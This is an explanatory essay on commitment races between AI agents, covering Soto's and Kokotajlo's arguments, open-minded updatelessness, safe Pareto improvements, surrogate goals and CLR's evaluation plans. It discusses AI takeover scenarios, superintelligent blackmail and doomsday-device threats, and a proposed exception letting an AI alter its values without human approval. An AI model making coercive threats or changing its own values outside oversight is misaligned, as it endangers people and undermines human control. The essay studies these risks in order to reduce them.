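People often reason that a superintelligence will manage things that look impossible to us, so it will surely manage to make a deal. Soto agreed that this is a good rule of thumb for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, where the human stays equally good however strong the machine becomes. But if you play against a copy of yourself, your opponent improves whenever you do.

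He argued that reaching Pareto-optimal deals, in which no party could do better without another doing worse, is more like playing against the copy. More intelligent agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to trick the system and get a slightly larger share. An optimist can reply that the first ability will grow much faster than the second, so that above some level agents of similar intelligence coordinate easily. Soto argued that this is an extra assumption, which isn't needed to predict that a superintelligence will beat humans at Go.

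The comparison with Go is incomplete because two bargainers both want to avoid a fight and can both use their intelligence to do so, while one Go player's win is always the other's loss. Copies would probably also be the easiest partners to make a deal with, since they start with the same idea of fairness. The argument has force when two agents are equally intelligent but started from different beliefs. Even then, it only removes one general reason for optimism, and Soto himself called it a coarse consideration.

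### Which agents would survive?

Perhaps agents that start fights don't last. Soto compared an updateless agent that commits early to a gambler who stakes everything on one belief. If a bet doubles your stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise, staking all your money every round gives the highest expected wealth but only a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. Someone who stakes a fifth of their money each time, as the Kelly rule for sizing bets recommends, never goes broke. An updateful agent is more like the second gambler because it gives up some bargaining advantage so that it can always avoid a fight.

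On the other hand, others can exploit an agent that always avoids fights, and it may lose most of its resources. Soto didn't know which effect would be stronger during the training of a single AI, among many AIs on Earth, or between civilisations in different galaxies. He also thought that selection might matter very little, and that how a superintelligence makes decisions might depend on accidents of its training and history.

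The Chicken payoffs suggest that stubborn and responsive agents could both persist. Suppose some agents always go straight, while the rest swerve for them and use a fair lottery among themselves to decide who swerves. If a fraction *h* always goes straight, a stubborn agent averages −10*h* and a responsive agent averages −0.5 − 0.5*h*. The two do equally well when *h* is 1/19, or about 5 per cent. Stubborn agents do better and spread when they are rarer than that, and do worse when they are more common. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −10, the two types do equally well when one agent in 1,999 is stubborn.

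This is mildly good news, since two stubborn agents would rarely meet. But selection works through many encounters in a large population, so it would have little effect if there are only a few superintelligences and their first serious conflict could be their last.

### Agents with a history

Kokotajlo became more hopeful in later comments under his own post. He agreed with Yudkowsky that any agent that deserves to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's bargainer is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. He was less sure about the AIs people will build. Developers might follow a textbook account of rationality and build a consequentialist on purpose. An AI might pick up consequentialist habits from its surroundings while it is still young and foolish. Or consequentialism might work well enough in most situations that the AI doesn't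 think of changing until it is already in a commitment race.

Still, he had two reasons to expect better:

- An agent that understands commitment races has good reason to stop being a consequentialist, and real agents mostly don't start out as consequentialists anyway. Evolution, culture or training is likely to have given them some defences against exploitation.
- Bullying pays if you expect to meet cowards. If many of the agents you'll meet have such defences, it gets you into nasty fights, and the others may gang up on you.

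He also sketched some defences. An agent could test whether it is being exploited and refuse any action that fails the test. It could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it has a better theory of bargaining, or learn from the norms of fairness that human cultures have developed. He expected AIs to be better than people at avoiding the trap. Even if they were only as good, he thought AIs that took over the world would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable government.

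The symmetry objection applies to these defences as well. Kokotajlo granted that an agent that never gives in can still suffer badly if others have already committed to hurting anyone who refuses. The others gain nothing by hurting the agent, so they haven't strictly exploited it, but it is still worse off. He suspected that various asymmetries favour fair agents, but wasn't confident that they are strong enough to eliminate the problem.

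Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to be stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He found it plausible that the answer is a messy mix of racing and trading, in which everyone tries to make the cleverest commitments they can as quickly as possible.

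Dai also doubted that human experience is reassuring, since people give in to threats all the time and governments often negotiate with terrorists. He saw no reason why AIs that learn about bargaining from people or defer to them would do better. He thought they might even do worse, because future threats could be unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai replied that a human exploiter has to keep its victims alive and fairly content, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand everything over. Kokotajlo conceded that AIs that defer to people would bargain about as well as those people do, and said that this scenario accounted for much of his worry about really nasty conflict.

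Kokotajlo's point about inherited defences is the best reason for hope in these exchanges. It doesn't require AIs to discover a perfect theory, and it explains why they might be cautious before thinking the matter through, which is when Soto thinks the danger is greatest. But it depends on how developers build and train AIs, so it gives no assurance about superintelligent agents in general.

### Soto's estimates

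Soto put numbers on his own view twice. At the end of his February 2024 post he listed several things that people tend to expect of superintelligences:

- Most of them will converge on the same precisely specified degree of updatelessness.
- That degree will be high.
- They will all be able to reason from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, setting aside what they know about their own position, and so trade acausally with all kinds of intelligences, including humans.
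- When they interact causally, they will easily coordinate on Pareto-optimal outcomes from the start, without falling into commitment races.

He wrote that this certainly did not look very likely, by which he meant above 80 per cent, and that he thought it unlikely, meaning below 50 per cent. He did not give a separate figure for each item.

In the comments, Soto singled out *logical handshakes* in causal interactions as perhaps one of the most likely items. In a logical handshake, each agent does its part of a plan because it has modelled the others and has good reason to expect them to do theirs. Commitment races can interfere, because an agent in a race is reluctant to model the others. But the handshake succeeds if all the agents start out confident enough in each other, or if they consider it safe to think about the plan and expect to gain enough from it. Soto found it conceivable that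 various practical measures could shrink the whole problem to almost nothing, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

In an August 2024 post on multi-agent experiments, Soto gave a 65 per cent probability to the claim that sufficiently intelligent AIs aligned with their principals, the people they act for, don't automatically solve catastrophic conflict. The estimate covers every kind of catastrophic conflict, but only for AIs that do what their principals want. It is not the probability of catastrophe, because people might solve the problem even if the AIs don't, or the conflict might never arise.

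Soto didn't derive any of these numbers from a model. He told Yudkowsky that he would put much more probability on superintelligences eventually coordinating if he became convinced that trapped priors aren't a problem.

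## Choosing a remedy: revisable commitments, safe Pareto improvements and experiments

Soto doubted that anyone could remove the trade-off behind commitment races, but he thought people could reduce its harm. Agents might learn to revise commitments they made in ignorance, or agree on ways to make a clash less destructive. By August 2024 he thought the best use of extra effort was to run large experiments on how AI agents interact.

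### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may have bad probabilities, and it may also have failed to think of some possibilities at all. One of Kokotajlo's two AIs, for example, might never have imagined that anyone could define bullying differently. Macé and colleagues compare this to playing a board game without knowing one of the rules. An updateless agent that discovers the rule halfway through has to decide whether to keep its plan. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery. An agent that uses open-minded updatelessness (OMU) works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility from the start, and switches to the plan that is best under that prior.

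Their example continues the game of Chicken between the predictor and Alice, who has resolved to go straight whatever she sees. She expected the predictor to swerve, but it goes straight. It now occurs to her that some predictors may go straight no matter what she does. She asks how likely she should have thought it, before the game began, that she would meet one. Asking how likely it is that she has just met one would be ordinary updating. She swerves if her answer is above 1/10, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation of a race.

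If her answer is 0.3, swerving saves her two points on average. If it is 0.05, she still goes straight and crashes, because only a reckless predictor would have gone straight against that plan. An open-minded agent can therefore knowingly drive into a collision, if the risk was a good one under its revised prior.

Others can also exploit an open-minded agent. A normal predictor that knows Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless predictors can go straight to make her think of them. Alice then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a stricter version of OMU that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would let others exploit the agent in this way. But at *p* = 0.3, the stricter Alice accepts an average of −3 when she could get −1 by swerving. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit, because they think the stricter one gives too much weight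 to avoiding exploitation.

Much depends on how Alice picks *p*, and there is no agreed method. If she treats the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, *p* is one half and she swerves. One popular rule for possibilities she has only just thought of keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. She could also consider what sort of evolution or training produces the agents she might meet, which is more realistic but much harder.

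OMU also doesn't help an agent that has thought of a danger but underestimated it. Both agents in the earlier calculation had thought of a counterpart that goes straight regardless, but gave it too low a probability. Neither has a reason to revise its prior unless one of them thinks of something new.

Soto wrote in February 2024 that OMU takes the trade-off between learning and strategicness as given and is an attempt to find partial commitments that seem sound from what we know of game theory today. He added that others disagreed and that the debate was continuing.

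A commenter under his post agreed with Soto that an agent may know of a specific reason why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as that others might punish it for doing so. If that reason is weighty enough, an agent following OMU can conclude that it should give OMU up, so the commenter didn't count this against OMU as a standard for good decisions. If the agent knows of no such reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded does harm, and the agent may as well continue.

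This is a good defence of OMU as a standard, but it doesn't help much with commitment races, because an agent in a race does have a specific reason, which is that it expects others to take advantage of anyone who might back down. Macé and colleagues list this among the conditions that could make an open-minded agent want to close its mind. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent could also close its mind to save computation, or because it distrusts the beliefs and preferences it might acquire later.

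The boomerang protocol, on which Soto gave feedback, makes commitments revisable by changing the system agents use to make them. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it during that time. Whoever committed later can also say "I withdraw unless the other does". The protocol only works if agents can't make believable commitments elsewhere, which its author considered the hardest part.

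### Making conflict cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and each has committed to demanding 60. Their demands are incompatible, so they go to war. The war destroys 80 units and the winner takes the remaining 20. If they are equally strong, each can expect 10. Now suppose they agree beforehand that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and honour the result. Nothing is destroyed, the simulated winner takes all 100 units, and each can expect 50. (These figures are only an illustration.)

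| | Real war | Simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
| First AI wins 70 per cent of the time | 14 and 6 | 70 and 30 |

The stronger AI keeps its advantage, and both are five times better off. Both still demand 60. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, April 2026), DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because they leave demands unchanged in this way. Persuading an agent to demand less can make it easier to exploit, and letting it demand more makes conflict more likely. An SPI of this kind avoids both risks as long as the demands really stay the same.

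An SPI may also leave much of the conflict in place. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their SPI leaves both demands unchanged and alters only what happens if negotiations fail. Each agent then tries to take over without using a doomsday device, so they still fight, but the outcome is better for both than if the device were used.

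A *surrogate goal* redirects threats toward something of little value. Suppose an AI guards a power station and designs its successor to care slightly more about a worthless sculpture than about the station. A blackmailer then has reason to threaten the sculpture instead. If the successor refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the station survives. For this to work, the successor must be as likely to give in to a threat against the sculpture as the original AI would have been to an equally credible threat against the station. Otherwise the blackmailer will threaten the station.

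According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld later developed the idea into the more rigorous and general concept of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

Soto mentioned SPIs once in his February 2024 post. He wrote that if people saw a young AI about to make a naive commitment because of a commitment race, they could teach it something they were already fairly sure was safe to know, such as SPIs. This fits his wider argument that learning about the other side is dangerous when it makes an agent back down, because an agent that learns about SPIs doesn't have to back down from anything.

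### How a safe Pareto improvement can fail

An earlier commitment may rule out a safe Pareto improvement. An AI that has bound itself to fight a real war whenever someone refuses its demand can't later agree to a simulated one. Developers could also rule one out by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't ask a human.

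Making conflict less damaging may also encourage AIs to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose again that two equally strong AIs are dividing 100 units. Each can demand either 60 or 40, and two demands of 40 lead to an equal split. Let *q* be the probability that the other side demands 60.

- If disagreement leads to a real war, demanding 60 is worth 60 − 50*q* and demanding 40 is worth 50 − 10*q*. The higher demand is better only when *q* is below one quarter.
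- If disagreement leads to a simulated war, demanding 60 is worth 60 − 10*q*. It is always better than demanding 40, by ten units.

Two AIs that both demand 60 and both honour the simulation's result still average 50 each. But an AI that has become used to demanding 60 will end up in a real war when it meets one that also demands 60 but won't accept simulations. An AI that expects a safe Pareto improvement to raise its counterpart's demands also has a reason not to agree to one.

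DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure such a counterpart. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 of everyone only because it expects most of them to join, when it would have demanded 50 if it had known this one wouldn't. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

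The agents may also disagree about which SPI to use. The stronger AI in the table would prefer a simulated war, in which it can expect 70, and the weaker AI would prefer to toss a coin for the whole resource, which gives it an expected 50 instead of 30. Both options are better for both sides than fighting, so the AIs have a new bargaining problem. They could make incompatible commitments about this one too.

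In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and two colleagues found conditions under which each agent, acting only in its own interest, prefers to use the same SPI, and under which no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. If two AIs each demand 60, giving in completely leaves 40, so each would be sure of at least 40, compared with 10 from a war. Roughly, an agent accepts only fallback deals that are no better for its counterpart than giving in completely would have been, so the counterpart gains nothing by provoking a breakdown.

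The result depends on several assumptions. The agents choose their commitments independently of each other, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this. They can verify exactly how a counterpart would have acted if they had committed to something else. And they don't expect agents that refuse to join the SPI to bargain harder against those that do.

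Soto's work bears on the last assumption. An agent that is afraid to use detailed information about its counterpart might still use a crude fact, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs, and could then demand more from everyone who does. DiGiovanni credits this objection to two other researchers and cites Soto on why an agent might be afraid of the details. If the objection holds, the trade-off between learning and strategicness affects SPIs after all, because it influences which agents are willing to join one.

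### CLR's work on hasty commitments

DiGiovanni's agenda addresses the race directly. In his example, each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, and the other AI can verify this only after a delay. Both may lock in 60 per cent before either learns what the other has done.

One possible fix is a conditional commitment, in which each AI demands 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, because each AI may fear that the other will exploit the condition, just as Soto's careful driver encourages the other driver to go straight.

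DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) adds a reason why a fairly careful agent might refuse to look at what the other side has done. Suppose Alice is working towards a sophisticated commitment that she can't yet make believable. If Bob thinks he can influence her in the meantime, he may commit to a high demand. To discourage this, she cuts off her own access to news of his commitments until hers is ready. DiGiovanni points out that Bob might do the same. This is milder than the race to know less that Soto feared, because neither has stopped thinking about strategy in general. But both would be planning without knowing what the other had committed to, which is the one fact that could prevent a clash.

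DiGiovanni expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but he isn't confident enough to rely on this. He plans for CLR to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs. CLR will also study what might close off the option and make a case to AI companies for keeping it open. Finally, it will prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material.

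One open question is timing. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, it may set them too high because it no longer has anything real at stake. SPIs in general may also be harder to secure for an agent that commits second. An agent might therefore need to adopt these remedies early, though adopting a surrogate goal early is much less dangerous than locking in a demand early.

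DiGiovanni also hopes to give AI developers a checklist of simple risk factors, but he says it would be of little use if most of the danger comes from broad commitment race dynamics, which he calls "hard to robustly intervene on". Soto's view is similar. An SPI reduces the damage after two agents have made incompatible commitments, but neither researcher has a dependable way to stop agents from making them.

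The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed its plans as the work has progressed. Its goal for 2026, set out in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, was to turn its SPI proposals into practical requests to AI companies. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside experts at a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of unambiguously bad behaviour, and CLR wrote the April agenda with this in mind. By the summer it had posted a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs, but very limited capacity was holding the work back. Of the eight fellows who joined in June, one was working on SPIs and six on the personalities that language models adopt. CLR's *Research* page also lists DiGiovanni's plan for 2027, with a warning that priorities may change as experts comment on it.

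### Testing populations of agents

In August 2024, Soto proposed studying these measures by experiment, because he thought theory alone wouldn't show which of them help. He wanted researchers to put large numbers of AI agents into open-ended environments, vary one feature at a time, and see how well the whole group does. One question he suggested bears directly on commitment races: whether more believable commitments, or more transparency, are good overall for fallible agents that deal with each other in ordinary language. In theory, believable commitments make both promises and threats more effective, and the balance probably depends on the mistakes that real agents make. He also asked which changes to an agent's character would most improve results if every agent had them, and which would help if only a minority did.

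Soto gave several reasons to prefer experiments to mathematics for this problem. Some patterns appear only at scale and would be missing from a simple model. Armed forces have used wargames for more than a century, and virologists simulate populations of individuals, because equations alone predict poorly in both fields. Experiments with AI agents are also cheaper than experiments with people, and they can test the same systems that researchers are worried about. A software prototype for such experiments, Concordia, already existed, with one language model acting as game master for the others.

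Soto named three conditions for this work to matter:

- No single AI quickly outgrows all the others and takes control. Soto leaned towards a future with many moderately superhuman agents, and was more confident that nobody should be nearly certain of the alternative.
- People can align individual AIs well enough for cooperation between them to be worth improving.
- Intelligent AIs don't solve the problem of conflict by themselves, to which he gave the 65 per cent probability mentioned earlier.

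He listed serious obstacles. Researchers can try only a few of the possible starting situations, and must guess at the rest. Giving agents access to the internet makes an experiment more realistic but also more dangerous. Somebody has to interpret enormous records of what the agents did, probably with the help of other AIs. The results may show only that some arrangement is a little safer than another, without revealing any new danger. His biggest worry was that we might not learn much about a long and complicated future from short, simple experiments. He thought the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to provide the evidence he wanted, but that researchers should start building the tools. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that objection but not his worry about generalisation.

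Commitment races are hard to study in such experiments. Copies of one model start with the same beliefs and may coordinate for that reason alone. A fairer test would use models from different developers, let them make binding demands, and vary the delay before each can see the other's demand. If the models clashed often, that would show that current models commit too hastily, but the test couldn't show that a much more capable agent is safe from a trapped prior.

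CLR's tests of individual models are a smaller step in the same direction. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he would run them and what he counts as a clear failure. In his agenda, he plans to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. One failure he wants to look for is a model facing a high-stakes decision and committing without first gathering relevant information, although it has good reason and enough time to do so. This is close to the behaviour Soto described. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he too is unsure how much we can learn from them about future AIs.
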